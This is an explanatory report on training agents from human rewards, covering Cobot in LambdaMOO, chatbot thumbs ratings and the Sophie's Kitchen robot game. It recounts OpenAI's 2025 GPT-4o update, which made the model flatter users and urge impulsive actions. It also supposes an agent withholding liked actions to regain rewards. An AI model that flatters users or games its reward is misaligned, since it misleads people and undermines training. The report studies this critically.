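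Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which deals with several rewards at once, often keep the rewards separate and combine them with a chosen formula. One option is to maximise the total reward of whichever person has received least. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, show that an agent following such a rule, unusually, still needs to observe rewards after deployment. In their example, chance first gives a reward of 4 to one of two objectives, and the agent then decides which of them gets another 4. If it knows which one has already had a reward, it can always bring both to 4. If it doesn't know, it will guess wrong half the time and leave one with nothing, so the lower total will average only 2.

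An agent that follows this kind of rule needs to keep receiving rewards after it has finished learning so that it can track who is behind. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can ignore rewards once its policy is fixed. Vamplew and Foale suggest using a reward model to predict the missing rewards, but a model that predicts the average would predict 2 for each objective and wouldn't show which one had received the 4. They therefore recommend training the agent with the predicted rewards from the start if the real ones won't be available later. The agent could then learn to prefer a safer option, such as one that always gives both objectives 3.

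Choosing whoever has received least would require an agent like Cobot to rely on people to keep sending rewards after they were satisfied. It also assumes that a 4 from one person means the same as a 4 from another, a comparison that Shelton designed his algorithm to avoid.

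## Who rewarded Cobot, and why did the rewards dwindle?

Cobot's users gave it little feedback at first and less over time. Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions on its own initiative. Users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about 5%, or roughly 21 a day.

The 5% probably understates how often people responded to remarks they had seen. Some of the 63,123 actions were decisions to say nothing, and others took place in Cobot's own home, where it was usually alone. Isbell and colleagues do not count these separately, so the share of Cobot's visible remarks that drew a response cannot be calculated from the published figures.

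### A few heavy trainers

Cobot received feedback from 254 users, about one in twenty of LambdaMOO's active accounts. Of these, 218 responded to 20 or fewer actions in five months, 21 responded to 21–49, and 15 responded to 50 or more. User M responded to 594, about 19% of all the actions that drew any feedback. User S, another of the most active trainers, responded to 69.

User M responded 594 times and each of the other 14 heaviest trainers at least 50 times, so together the 15 responded at least 1,294 times. If they seldom responded to the same action, then 6% of the trainers gave feedback on at least 41% of the actions that received any. Isbell and colleagues call these committed users Cobot's "parents".

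Many of the other users were probably just trying out a new command. The counts also include hugs and spanks, and the team does not say how many responses were of each kind.

This concentration affects any average over the whole community. If User M had gone on holiday for a fortnight, Cobot's feedback would have dropped by about a fifth, even if nobody's opinion of Cobot had changed.

### The falling average

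Researchers usually judge a reinforcement learning agent by whether its average reward rises. Isbell and colleagues plotted the total reward Cobot had received so far, divided by its number of actions, and this average fell.

They also plotted the average with the signs ignored, so that a punishment of −1 counted the same as a reward of +1. This average measures the amount of feedback, and it fell too, which means users were responding less. If users had only switched from rewarding Cobot to punishing it, the ordinary average would have fallen while the unsigned one stayed level.

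Users may also have grown less happy with Cobot. Suppose that 100 early actions drew nine rewards and one punishment, and 100 later ones drew three rewards and two punishments. Both curves would fall, the ordinary average from 0.08 to 0.01 and the unsigned average from 0.10 to 0.05, but the share of punishments would rise from 10% to 40%. Isbell and colleagues give only combined totals for rewards and punishments, so we can't tell from their counts whether something like this happened.

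The figure's caption also has a mistake. In the paper that Isbell and colleagues submitted in October 2000 and in the 2006 article, it describes the horizontal axis as counting only the actions that drew reward or punishment. There were 3,171 of those, but the axis runs to about 60,000. The vertical scale doesn't fit the caption either. Ignoring signs, the feedback from Users M and S adds up to about 714. Divided by 3,171, that gives 0.23 from these two people alone, but the axis stops at 0.2. The average must therefore be over all of Cobot's actions.

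An average over all actions falls when people respond less often as well as when they respond less strongly, whereas an average over only the rewarded actions would measure just the strength of their responses. Isbell and colleagues interpret the decline as people responding less often.

A running average can also keep falling long after people have stopped changing their behaviour. Suppose users responded to 10% of Cobot's first 5,000 actions, while the commands were new, and to a steady 4% after that, with each response worth 1. The running average would be 0.10 after 5,000 actions, 0.055 after 20,000 and 0.045 after 60,000. A falling curve could therefore come from either a burst of interest at the launch or a decline that lasted all summer.

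### Novelty or satisfaction?

Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. One is that users' tastes change over time. LambdaMOO residents valued novelty highly, and the team had seen many objects there amuse people at first and annoy them later. If the same happened to roll calls, Cobot was learning from rewards that no longer matched what people wanted.

Cobot's earlier history somewhat supports this. Each time the team added a major feature, such as social statistics or longer conversations, interactions with Cobot rose sharply, then levelled off at a higher rate than before. Users also came to recognise Cobot's canned replies and asked for better ones. But this evidence is about how much attention Cobot received before it began learning from rewards. Isbell and colleagues acknowledge that drift in tastes is hard to quantify.

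The other explanation is that users stopped responding once Cobot behaved as they wished, because they had no reason to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional lapse. The team cites Users M and S as evidence. Cobot learned policies that matched their preferences and shifted its behaviour towards those preferences when they were in the room, and both users gave feedback less often as the experiment went on.

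This evidence is not as strong as Isbell and colleagues say, because it comes from two people, chosen partly because Cobot had learned clear preferences from them. Most of the other trainers gave too little feedback for Cobot to learn much, and the policies it learned for them stayed close to random. Those users stopped training Cobot even though it can't have satisfied them by learning their tastes. Satisfaction with what Cobot had learned could explain why a few heavy trainers stopped giving feedback, but the rest more likely lost interest.

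Even for Users M and S, other explanations fit the same curves:

- **Boredom.** User M may have enjoyed roll calls in May and been tired of them by September. A bored user might punish Cobot, but might also just ignore it.
- **Fewer visits.** The curves for individual users appear to average over all of Cobot's actions, including those it took while the user was away. If User M began to visit half as often, the curve would fall even if User M responded just as readily when present.
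- **Giving up.** Someone who saw no result from her rewards could reasonably conclude that they did nothing. In a crowded room, averaging everyone's policies would have made roll calls only slightly more common for User M's sake, which would have been hard to notice.
- **Silencing Cobot.** A user who was fed up could gag Cobot and never see its remarks again. In the reward log, she would look the same as a user who was perfectly happy.

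The team could have checked some of these explanations. The logs recorded who was present at each action, so the team could have calculated how often User M responded while present. To test for satisfaction, they could have reset User M's weights to 0 without warning. A satisfied trainer would probably have noticed that the roll calls had become rarer and started rewarding them again, while a bored one would not. Isbell and colleagues report neither the calculation nor such a test.

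### Why average reward was a poor score

Whichever explanation is right, the average reward combines how often Cobot did something a user liked with how often she rewarded it when it did. Suppose that at first one in five of Cobot's remarks pleases a user and she rewards half of those, so Cobot receives an average of 0.10 per remark. Months later, three in five please her, but she rewards only one in ten of those, so the average is 0.06. Cobot's average reward has fallen by 40% even though it pleases her three times as often.

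An agent that aimed only to maximize this average could also learn to withhold actions that users like. If User M stopped rewarding roll calls once they were common, an agent able to plan over weeks might earn more reward by withholding them for a while, so that User M would start rewarding them again. Cobot's learning was too simple for this.

Isbell and colleagues rightly conclude that average reward is an inadequate measure for an agent like Cobot. But if a rising average counts as success and a falling one counts as a sign of satisfied users, no result can count as failure. The claim that Cobot learned successfully therefore has to rest on other evidence, and the team compared each user's rewards with the policy Cobot learned from them.

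A designer can also leave silence out of the score. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) trains a small language model on its users' reactions. It first uses another model to judge whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, with instructions to treat silence, sarcasm, hedging and moving on without a word as unclear. Only clear verdicts receive a score, from 0 for a wrong answer to 100 for one that is exactly right. Under this rule, Cobot's score would not have dropped just because User M went quiet, but it would still have depended on the people who kept responding, who might not have been typical.

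Some later researchers go further and treat a person's reward as a comment on the agent's current behaviour, so praise should fade as the behaviour becomes routine.

### How often people rate chatbots

Today's chatbots collect rewards much as Cobot did, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply, but people rarely use them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks in spring 2025. The developers had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant, containing some 36,000 turns, and rated about 200 of those turns, or 0.6%.

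These ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at most 120 of the 372 developers, or about a third, rated anything. The true number may be much lower, because one person could have rated several conversations. The researchers had excluded anyone who made ten or fewer requests, so even fairly regular users mostly did not use the buttons.

Cobot's 5% looks high by comparison, but five to twenty people were usually in the Living Room, so it comes to between 0.25% and 1% of actions per person present. This estimate is rough, and hugs made it easier to respond to Cobot, but it suggests that individual LambdaMOO users were not unusually generous with feedback.

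Nam and colleagues attribute the lack of ratings to people's reluctance to interrupt their work. This explanation is simpler than either of those proposed for Cobot, and it doesn't depend on what users think of the agent.

The researchers then used a language model to classify the tone of what the developers typed next. It labelled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. These figures are approximate, since the labels matched human judgement in 75% of a checked sample. Developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next. The correlation was only 0.15, but it suggests that some people who stop giving feedback have given up on the tool.

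Written praise is rare among the general public as well. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried again with a correction or clarification in 26.5% of messages, and expressed praise or satisfaction in 1.25%. Satisfied users may end the conversation without comment, and Isbell's team thought User M had stopped responding to Cobot for a similar reason. But users who have lost patience may also leave without saying so.

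Users have a practical reason to complain more than they praise, because a correction may get them a better answer within seconds and praise gets them nothing new. Complaints are also concentrated in long conversations, probably because people who got what they wanted have already left. After the fifth turn, 83% of the messages that Jin and colleagues classified were attempts to correct or refine an earlier request.

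Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback if they know that models will learn from it. Cobot is a reason for caution, because its users' feedback dwindled even though they had commands made specifically for training it.

Even the praise people give can be hard to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also finds that positive feedback is rare, both in WildChat and in a second collection of conversations. Software that scored the toxicity of users' messages rated requests that led to praise as slightly more toxic than requests chosen at random. This may be because some users praised a chatbot for going along with an abusive request, which a developer would not want to reward.

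### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model too *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough of the problem to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

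OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still describes such ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

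An invented example shows the effect of the weights. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.88 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70, even though the individual scores are the same. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

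The episode doesn't show that ratings alone made the model sycophantic. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and fresher data, and OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment, and doesn't include a test in which only the ratings changed or the number of users who supplied them.

The stronger evidence concerns how OpenAI judged the update before release. It gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

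Cobot's average reward fell even as it learned to suit its most devoted trainer, while GPT-4o won approval from its trial users even as it became worse in ways that OpenAI cared about. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the week of the withdrawal, OpenAI concedes that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and says it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is harder to observe. A thumbs-up is a reaction to a single reply. Whether people keep coming back is better evidence of long-term satisfaction, but as Nam and colleagues point out, developers learn this late and can't tell from it what went wrong.

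## Did Cobot learn what its users wanted?

A falling average reward could mean several things, so Isbell and colleagues instead examined the policy Cobot had learned for each user, compared it with that user's rewards, and checked whether Cobot behaved differently when the user was in the room.

### Most policies stayed close to random

For the vast majority of the 254 trainers, Cobot's policy still gave all nine actions about the same probability after five months.

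Most users had given too little feedback to reveal a strong preference, and Isbell and colleagues add that some may not have had a consistent one. Cobot would have learned much the same policy for a user who didn't care what it talked about as for one who hated hearing about politics but punished it for that only three times. This would have been a problem only for the second user.

The team measured how far a policy was from uniform by its *entropy*, which describes how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

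H = −Σ p(a) × ln p(a)

The sum runs over the actions. Entropy is 0 when the agent always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, ln 9 or about 2.2, when all nine are equally likely. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive measure, the number of equally likely actions that would be just as unpredictable.

| Policy | Favourite | Probability of favourite | Entropy | Equivalent number of actions |
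|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | 0.11 each | 2.2 | 9 |
| User S | Social commentary | 0.38 | 1.93 | 6.9 |
| User M | Roll calls (both kinds) | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.03 |

User M's 0.99 covers two actions, the noun roll call and the verb-phrase roll call. An even split between them would have contributed 2 × (−0.495 × ln 0.495), or about 0.70, to the entropy. The reported entropy is 0.03, so nearly all the weight must have been on one of them. Even 0.99 on one action and 0.01 on one other gives an entropy of 0.056, so the larger share must have been about 0.994, which rounds to the published 0.99.

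User M may still have liked the other kind of roll call. An algorithm that maximizes reward moves towards whichever action earns the most on average, however small the margin. If User M typically gave 1 for one kind and 0.9 for the other, the policy with the highest reward would use the first kind every time, even though people who slightly prefer one option don't usually want it every time.

Cobot learned much less about User S, who had given far less feedback than User M. If the other eight actions had shared the remaining 0.62 probability equally, the entropy would have been 1.95, very close to the reported 1.93. Cobot had therefore learned that User S liked social commentary, but almost nothing about how User S ranked the other actions.

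### Rewards, policy and behaviour

For Users M and S, the team compared three numbers for each of the nine actions:

- **Reward:** the user's average reward for that action, minus the user's average reward across all actions.
- **Policy:** the probability of the action in the policy Cobot learned for that user, minus 1/9.
- **Behaviour:** how often Cobot took the action while the user was present, minus how often it took the action overall.

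If Cobot had learned a user's preferences and acted on them, all three numbers should be positive for the actions the user liked and negative for the others. User M's numbers fit this prediction well. Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards User M's preferences when User M was in the room and became more even again after User M left. Isbell and colleagues found the same pattern for User S, though it was harder to see in the charts.

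They also scored the match by ranking the nine actions on each measure and counting how often the two rankings disagreed. When actions had equal or nearly equal values, they used the order that gave the fewest disagreements. Agreement was "near-perfect" for User M and "very strong" for User S.

This is a lenient test for User M. Eight of the nine actions each had a probability of about 0.006, so their order may not have affected the score. In that case, near-perfect agreement shows little more than that User M's favourite action came first in both rankings. Isbell and colleagues don't say how close two values had to be to count as nearly equal.

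The measure of behaviour, however, probably understates the shift. The text describes a comparison with times when the user was absent, but according to the caption, the team subtracted Cobot's behaviour over the whole period, including the user's own visits. If User M was present for a quarter of Cobot's actions, a real difference of 20 percentage points would appear as 15.

One user could roughly double how often Cobot started a roll call. Suppose User M is in a room with two users whose policies are uniform, and Cobot gives all three policies equal weight. The probability of a roll call is 0.99 under User M's policy and 2/9 under each of the others, so the combined probability is (0.99 + 0.22 + 0.22) / 3, or about 48%. Without User M it would be 22%. At Cobot's usual pace of about 17 actions an hour, that is about eight roll calls an hour instead of four.

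The Living Room was usually busier than this, which would have diluted User M's influence. User S would have had even less effect. In a room with four others, the chance of social commentary would have risen from 11% to 16%, or about one extra remark an hour, which User S might never have noticed.

Some shift in behaviour was bound to happen, because the team had programmed Cobot to include the policy of everyone present. The shift shows that this part of the software worked and that other people's policies did not hide the effect of User M's. It is not independent evidence that Cobot had learned the right thing. Other users might also have contributed to the shift, for example if User M's friends tended to visit at the same time and also liked roll calls.

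### Preferences that depended on the situation

Isbell and colleagues also wanted to know whether Cobot had learned when a user liked an action. Each feature had nine weights, one per action, which they treated as a vector. They measured the angle between each feature's vector and the vector of bias weights, which recorded the actions the user liked in general.

The reason for this comparison is that, in such algorithms, a reward usually changes the bias weights and the weights of every other active feature in the same direction. If a user's preferences don't depend on how busy the room is, the weights for busyness should end up as a scaled copy of the bias weights, with an angle near 0°. A large angle suggests that the user rewarded different actions when the room was busy.

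The feature's weights also had to be far enough from 0 to matter. The team required a length of at least 0.2 for users with strong general preferences and 0.1 for those with weak ones. By this test, most users' policies did not depend on the situation, and User M's was one of these. Four of the most active trainers were exceptions:

| User | Features that mattered | Angle | What the team inferred |
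|---|---|---|---|
| O | Recent and repeated roll calls | 40° | Especially disliked roll calls when there had been several, or when Cobot reused one |
| O | How fast the room, and User O, were producing events | 27–33° | Had a similar effect on User O's rewards |
| B | Presence of people who often interacted with User B | 10° | Perhaps ignored Cobot when among friends |
| C | Recent roll calls by other users | 34° | Had strong preferences during a "roll call party" |
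| P | Which room Cobot was in | 22° | Wanted different things at Cobot's home |

User O's result is plausible, since many people who dislike a joke dislike it more the third time. The 40° angle is also well below 90°, so the feature mostly strengthened User O's general preferences rather than reversing them.

The result for User B is the weakest. It only just reaches the team's 10° cut-off, and the proposed explanation doesn't fit the measure well. If User B simply gave less feedback when friends were around, the feature's weight vector should have been shorter but still pointed the same way. Isbell and colleagues don't say whether User C wanted Cobot to join a roll call party or stay out of it.

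User P followed Cobot to its home and trained it there. Cobot acted more often there and was usually alone, so User P got quicker results and did not have to share control. But Cobot also had fewer possible actions there, with no strangers to introduce and nobody else's remarks to turn into roll calls. User P may have had the same tastes in both rooms and rewarded Cobot differently because its options were different.

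The angles can also mislead in both directions. Suppose that, for noun roll calls, a user has a weight of 1 on the bias and 1 on a feature that is on when the room is busy, and that all the other weights are 0. The angle is 0°, so the team's test would find no dependence on the situation. But if scores become probabilities in the common way described earlier, the chance of a noun roll call when this user is alone with Cobot rises from 25% to 48% when the feature is on. The test detects a change in which actions a user prefers but misses a change in how strongly the user prefers them.

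Chance can also produce a large angle. Suppose a user likes two actions equally and rewards each 25 times, and each reward adds the same amount to that action's weight. If a yes-or-no feature happens to be on for ten of the 50 rewards, those ten will split 7–3 or more unevenly between the two actions about 29% of the time. A 7–3 split gives an angle of 22°, the same as User P's. Cobot had more than a dozen features for each user, so a few angles of this size could appear by luck. Isbell and colleagues give no margin of error for the angles. They support their interpretations with their own observations of these users, which they call "anecdotal evidence" that the features "make sense".

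### How strong is the evidence?

The Cobot team had a fair claim to success. They put a learning agent into a community they did not control and let anyone train it for five months. Despite sparse feedback and some wrongly credited hugs, Cobot learned User M's favourite kind of remark and made it more often when User M was around. Isbell and colleagues won the best paper award at the 2001 Autonomous Agents conference for this work. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credited Cobot as the first software agent to learn from both human reward and punishment.

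In October 2000 the team described its results as "preliminary but compelling". The 2006 journal article omits "preliminary" and calls Cobot "perhaps the first successful application of reinforcement learning" in such a complex online social environment, although its results come from the same five months of logs.

The team's evidence shows that Cobot's learning algorithm worked for at least two people. Cobot calculated User M's policy from User M's rewards, so a match between the policy and the rewards means that the algorithm worked despite the noise. The team did not measure whether User M enjoyed the Living Room more as a result. The average reward for an action is also not a fixed measure of how much someone likes it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) presents experiments in which the feedback people gave an agent depended on how it was already behaving,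 so a reward for a roll call in September may not have meant what it meant in May.

The experiment also had no control group. Cobot learned from everyone who trained it, so we can't tell whether users would have been just as happy with a Cobot that kept choosing actions at random. They might have been, since Cobot was choosing nearly at random for most of them anyway, and they had liked it before it could learn.

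The detailed results also come from very few people. Isbell and colleagues describe the learned preferences of six of 254 users, chosen because their policies were clearly different from uniform or varied with the situation. The researchers mention "several other users" with milder preferences but don't say how many of the 15 heaviest trainers ended up with a policy that suited them. In their 2001 conference paper, they show the three-way comparison only for User M and say the results for User S were similar.

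Nobody could repeat the experiment with the same community, but the team could have run a comparison within it. For example, Cobot could have used its learned policies on some days and chosen actions at random on others, without anyone being told which. The team could then have counted how often User M joined in with Cobot's remarks, stayed in the room or silenced it on both kinds of day. That would have tested whether learning made Cobot better company, without relying on the rewards it had learned from.

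## How could a player train the robot in Sophie's Kitchen?

Cobot's users could reward whatever they liked, but everyone who played Sophie's Kitchen had to get Sophie, the simulated robot, to make cake batter and put it in the oven.

### The kitchen and the recipe

Sophie stands in the middle of a small kitchen, surrounded by a shelf, a table and an oven, and faces one of them at a time. The three form a ring, so Sophie can always turn left or right to face another.

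Five objects start on the shelf: flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The bowl can be empty or hold flour, eggs, both unmixed, or batter. The tray can be empty, full of batter or baked. The flour, eggs and spoon never change. Sophie can hold only one object at a time, and adding flour to the bowl doesn't use the flour up, so Sophie has to put it down before picking up anything else.

Besides turning, Sophie can pick up an object from the place it is facing, put down what it is holding, or use it on another object in front of it. All of its actions always work. For example, using the spoon on a bowl of flour and eggs turns them into batter, and using the bowl on the tray pours the batter in.

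Thomaz gives an example of a successful sequence that takes 28 actions. Sophie carries the bowl to the table, goes back to the shelf for the flour, the eggs, the spoon and the tray, one at a time, pours the batter into the tray and puts the tray in the oven. Many other sequences work. Under the published rules, Sophie could do all the mixing at the shelf and turn straight to the oven, which would take only 15 actions.

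If Sophie puts the eggs or the spoon in the oven, the word "Disaster" immediately flashes on the screen, the kitchen resets and Sophie starts again at the shelf. When Sophie finishes the cake, the word "Goal!" appears and the kitchen also resets.

A state consists of which way Sophie is facing, where each object is, and what is in the bowl and the tray. Thomaz and colleagues put the number of states on the order of 10,000, with two to seven actions available in each. Sophie has seven at the start, when it can turn either way or pick up any of the five objects.

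Counting from the rules gives a similar figure. Five objects can be arranged in 648 ways among three places and Sophie's hand, which holds at most one. Multiplying by the three directions Sophie can face, the bowl's five states and the tray's three gives 29,160 combinations. Some of these never come up in play, such as those with the spoon in the oven.

Sophie kept a separate Q-value for every action in every state, as the cleaning robot did. Cobot's weights let it apply a user's general liking for roll calls in any situation, but Sophie could not apply what it learned in one state to another. If it learned to add flour to the bowl while the eggs were on the shelf, it still had to learn separately to add flour while the eggs were on the table.

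### Sending a reward

To send a reward, a player clicked anywhere on the picture of the kitchen, which made a rectangular box appear. Dragging the mouse up made the box greener, for a positive message, and dragging it down made it redder, for a negative one. The player could adjust the box before releasing the button, which sent Sophie a number between −1 and 1.

Sophie kept acting while the player gave rewards. It paused slightly after each action to show the movement on the screen and to give the player time to respond. If the player sent more than one reward before Sophie's next action, only the latest counted, so the reward for an action could not exceed 1. Cobot's users, by contrast, could make a reward bigger by repeating it.

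As with Cobot, a player who responded slowly could still reward the wrong action. The method in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, a later case study, allows for this delay by spreading each reward over several recent actions.

Sophie also received rewards from the kitchen itself. A disaster brought −1, and finishing the cake brought a positive reward. Each non-goal state brought −0.04, to encourage short sequences of actions.

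In the first study, players came to the lab and read written instructions that listed the steps for baking the cake. They practised with the mouse, pressed "Start" and trained Sophie for as long as they liked, which the researchers expected to take 20 to 40 minutes. The experimenter then tested whether Sophie could bake the cake unaided, and players earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well she did. All but one of the 18 players taught Sophie to bake the cake.

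### What players were told about object rewards

Players could also attach a reward to an object. If a player pressed the mouse button while pointing at the bowl, the bowl lit up and the game recorded the reward as applying to the bowl. Thomaz expected people to prefer commenting on particular parts of a scene, and object rewards let her test this.

According to the instructions, clicking on an object told Sophie that the feedback was about that object, "As in, 'Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about...'" Clicking anywhere else meant the feedback was about everything in general.

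Sophie's learning algorithm ignored which object a player rewarded, and treated a reward of 0.5 for the bowl exactly like a general reward of 0.5. The game still logged the object, which gave the researchers some evidence of what the player had in mind. Players did not know that the object made no difference, though they could find out by watching Sophie.

The study's main finding is that many players used object rewards to point to what Sophie should do next, so it matters how clearly the instructions ruled this out. Thomaz's thesis and the conference paper both say that the instructions "clearly stated" that object rewards were feedback messages. The instructions did put them under the heading "Feedback Messages", and they told players that they could only give feedback and could not tell Sophie what actions to do.

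The lab instructions did not require feedback to be about something Sophie had already done. A player who clicked on the flour and sent a green message could have meant "well done for using the flour" or "use the flour now", and "this is what I'm talking about" fits either meaning. Players could also have read the rule against telling Sophie what to do as a description of the game's controls, which had no buttons for Sophie's actions.

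In a later online version, Thomaz told players more explicitly that they could give feedback messages "after Sophie does an action". If the lab instructions had included those words, using an object reward to indicate a future action would have been a clearer departure from them. As it was, some players may simply have chosen one reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence. This still matters to a designer, because people who train robots at home will probably read their instructions less carefully than paid volunteers do.

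### From a reward to a Q-value

Sophie learned by the same update rule as the cleaning robot. The rule moves an action's old Q-value part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Thomaz set the learning rate α to 0.3 and the discount factor γ to 0.75.

Suppose that all the Q-values start at 0. Sophie is facing the table with the flour in its hand and the empty bowl in front of it. It uses the flour on the bowl, and the player sends +0.8. If the algorithm adds this to the kitchen's −0.04, the total reward is 0.76, and the new Q-value for using the flour is:

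0 + 0.3 × (0.76 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.228

If the player had sent nothing, the Q-value would have fallen to 0.3 × (−0.04), or −0.012.

On later trials, some of the credit for adding the flour passes back to the actions before it, as it did for the cleaning robot.

The discount factor of 0.75 is low for such a long task. If finishing the cake is worth 1, that reward is worth only 0.75¹⁴, or about 0.018, at the first action of the 15-action sequence, and about 0.0004 at the start of Thomaz's 28-action example. Sophie would also have to finish a cake by luck before it could learn anything from the goal. It could therefore learn little about the early steps from the kitchen's own rewards, and had to learn them mostly from the player.

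### How Sophie chose its next action

The published descriptions differ on how Sophie chose actions. Thomaz's thesis describes a random choice weighted towards actions with higher Q-values. The conference paper describes a random choice among the actions with the highest Q-values "within a bound", meaning that Sophie treated values close to the best one as ties.

The difference could have affected how much one reward changed Sophie's behavior. Suppose the bound is 0.1. After the first reward in the example, using the flour on the bowl has a Q-value of 0.228 and the alternatives have 0. Under the conference paper's rule, Sophie would add the flour every time it was in that state, unless later updates brought the values closer together. Under the thesis's rule, it would sometimes still try something else. A bound also keeps the small penalty of −0.012 for an unrewarded action from making Sophie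 avoid that action.

Under either rule, a reward changed what Sophie did only when Sophie returned to the same state. If a player punished Sophie for picking up the spoon too early, it went on to its next action without dropping the spoon or looking sorry, and the player might have to wait until the next trial to see any effect. Thomaz and Breazeal point out that returning to a state can take a very long time, so players had to judge their rewards by improvements that could appear several minutes later. The researchers later changed Sophie to respond to punishment at once.

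### Why a game and a simulated robot?

A browser game would let Thomaz and Breazeal collect data from many untrained people. Reinforcement learning is also difficult on a physical robot, and Thomaz and colleagues list long training times and the difficulty of exploring safely among the practical problems. In the game, a mistake such as putting a spoon in the oven set the player back a few seconds.

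The players in the lab sessions were not fully representative of the general public. Thomaz recruited all 18 by email from the MIT campus. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the group probably included both beginners and people who knew the subject well. Someone who knew how Q-learning works might have been less likely to use reward to guide the robot's next action.

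For the online studies, Thomaz advertised on MIT mailing lists and Craigslist. She removed the bowl and spoon from the task, so Sophie only had to put the flour and eggs in the tray and the tray in the oven. People could then train Sophie in 5 to 15 minutes instead of about 30. Thomaz offered players a raffle for a $100 Amazon voucher instead of paying each one, because she worried that people would play repeatedly for the money.

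The game left out much of what happens when someone teaches a robot in person. Thomaz's thesis also describes Leonardo, a physical robot at the Media Lab that responded to speech, including phrases such as "good job" and "not quite", and could show through its face and gaze what it was attending to. In the original version of Sophie's Kitchen, a player could not speak to Sophie, show it how to crack an egg or move the bowl closer. The researchers deliberately limited players to the coloured box to see what people would do when reward was all they had. The study therefore cannot show how often people would use reward to direct a robot they could talk to.

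Sophie also never misjudged what was in the bowl or dropped anything. A physical robot might correctly decide to fetch the eggs but knock them off the shelf. Its trainer would then have to decide whether to reward the choice or punish the result, and the robot would have to work out which one the feedback was for. Players in Sophie's Kitchen never faced this problem, so their rewards are easier to interpret than those given to a real kitchen robot would be.

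## What did players use the reward for?

The 18 people who trained Sophie in the lab used reward to judge what it had just done, which is the use the algorithm was designed for. Most of them also seem to have used it to indicate what Sophie should do next. They gave more praise than punishment, perhaps partly to encourage the robot, and they changed how they gave rewards as they worked out how Sophie learned. Thomaz and colleagues believed their paper was the first to report such observations.

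### The data

Besides actions and rewards, the game logged every state change, disaster and finished cake, with the step number and the clock time. Afterwards the players rated 18 statements from 1 to 7 and talked informally with an experimenter.

A software error interrupted four players on the first day of testing. The researchers used data from all 18 people to study overall reward behaviour, but some other analyses cover only the 13 who finished the task. The five left out are presumably the four interrupted players and the one who failed to teach Sophie the recipe.

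Players were paid $5 to $10 in total according to the conference paper, but the consent form in Thomaz's thesis offered $5 plus up to $10 more for speed and accuracy. Thomaz also told players in the written instructions that their training time would count towards their score. Anyone hoping for the larger payment therefore had a reason to hurry Sophie towards the next step instead of waiting to judge each action.

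### Rewards for objects Sophie had not just used

Eight of the 18 players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had just used. If players had used these rewards only to comment on the past, nearly all of them should have gone to that object, as was roughly true for some players. Random clicks among the five objects would have hit it about one time in five.

The researchers suspected that many of the other rewards were *guidance* about what the agent should do next, rather than *feedback* on what it had already done. To check, they looked at times when Sophie was facing the shelf and the bowl or tray was on it, empty. Sophie had done nothing useful with an empty bowl or tray, so a player who gave it a positive reward was probably not praising anything Sophie did with it. The researchers left out the flour, eggs and spoon because some players had Sophie put them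 back on the shelf after use, and might have been praising that.

Fifteen of the 18 players sent at least one reward of this kind. For well over half of the players, these made up what Thomaz and colleagues call a substantial percentage of their rewards to the bowl and tray.

The interviews support this. Many players said they had clicked on an object to show Sophie what to use next or what to avoid. Others had tried this and concluded it didn't work. In an early write-up of the study, Thomaz and Breazeal also mention players who had not understood what an object reward would mean. They don't say how many people gave each answer.

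### How the algorithm misreads guidance

Sophie's algorithm credited every reward to the action just finished. Suppose that a trial has just begun, with all five objects on the shelf and all the Q-values at 0. Sophie picks up the spoon and then puts it back. The player wants it to start with the bowl, so she clicks on the bowl and sends +0.8. As in the earlier example, assume that the algorithm adds this to the kitchen's −0.04. Sophie then happens to pick up the spoon and put it back again, and the player repeats her message:

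| Sophie's action | Player's reward | New Q-value of that action |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the spoon | None | −0.012 |
| Puts the spoon back | +0.8 for the bowl | 0.228 |
| Picks up the spoon | None | 0.031 |
| Puts the spoon back | +0.8 for the bowl | 0.395 |

The player has asked for the bowl twice, and the Q-value of picking up the bowl is still 0. The algorithm has instead learned that putting the spoon back is good. Some of that credit has also passed back to picking up the spoon, because doing so leads to a state with a valuable action. If this continued, Sophie could end up repeatedly picking up the spoon and putting it back.

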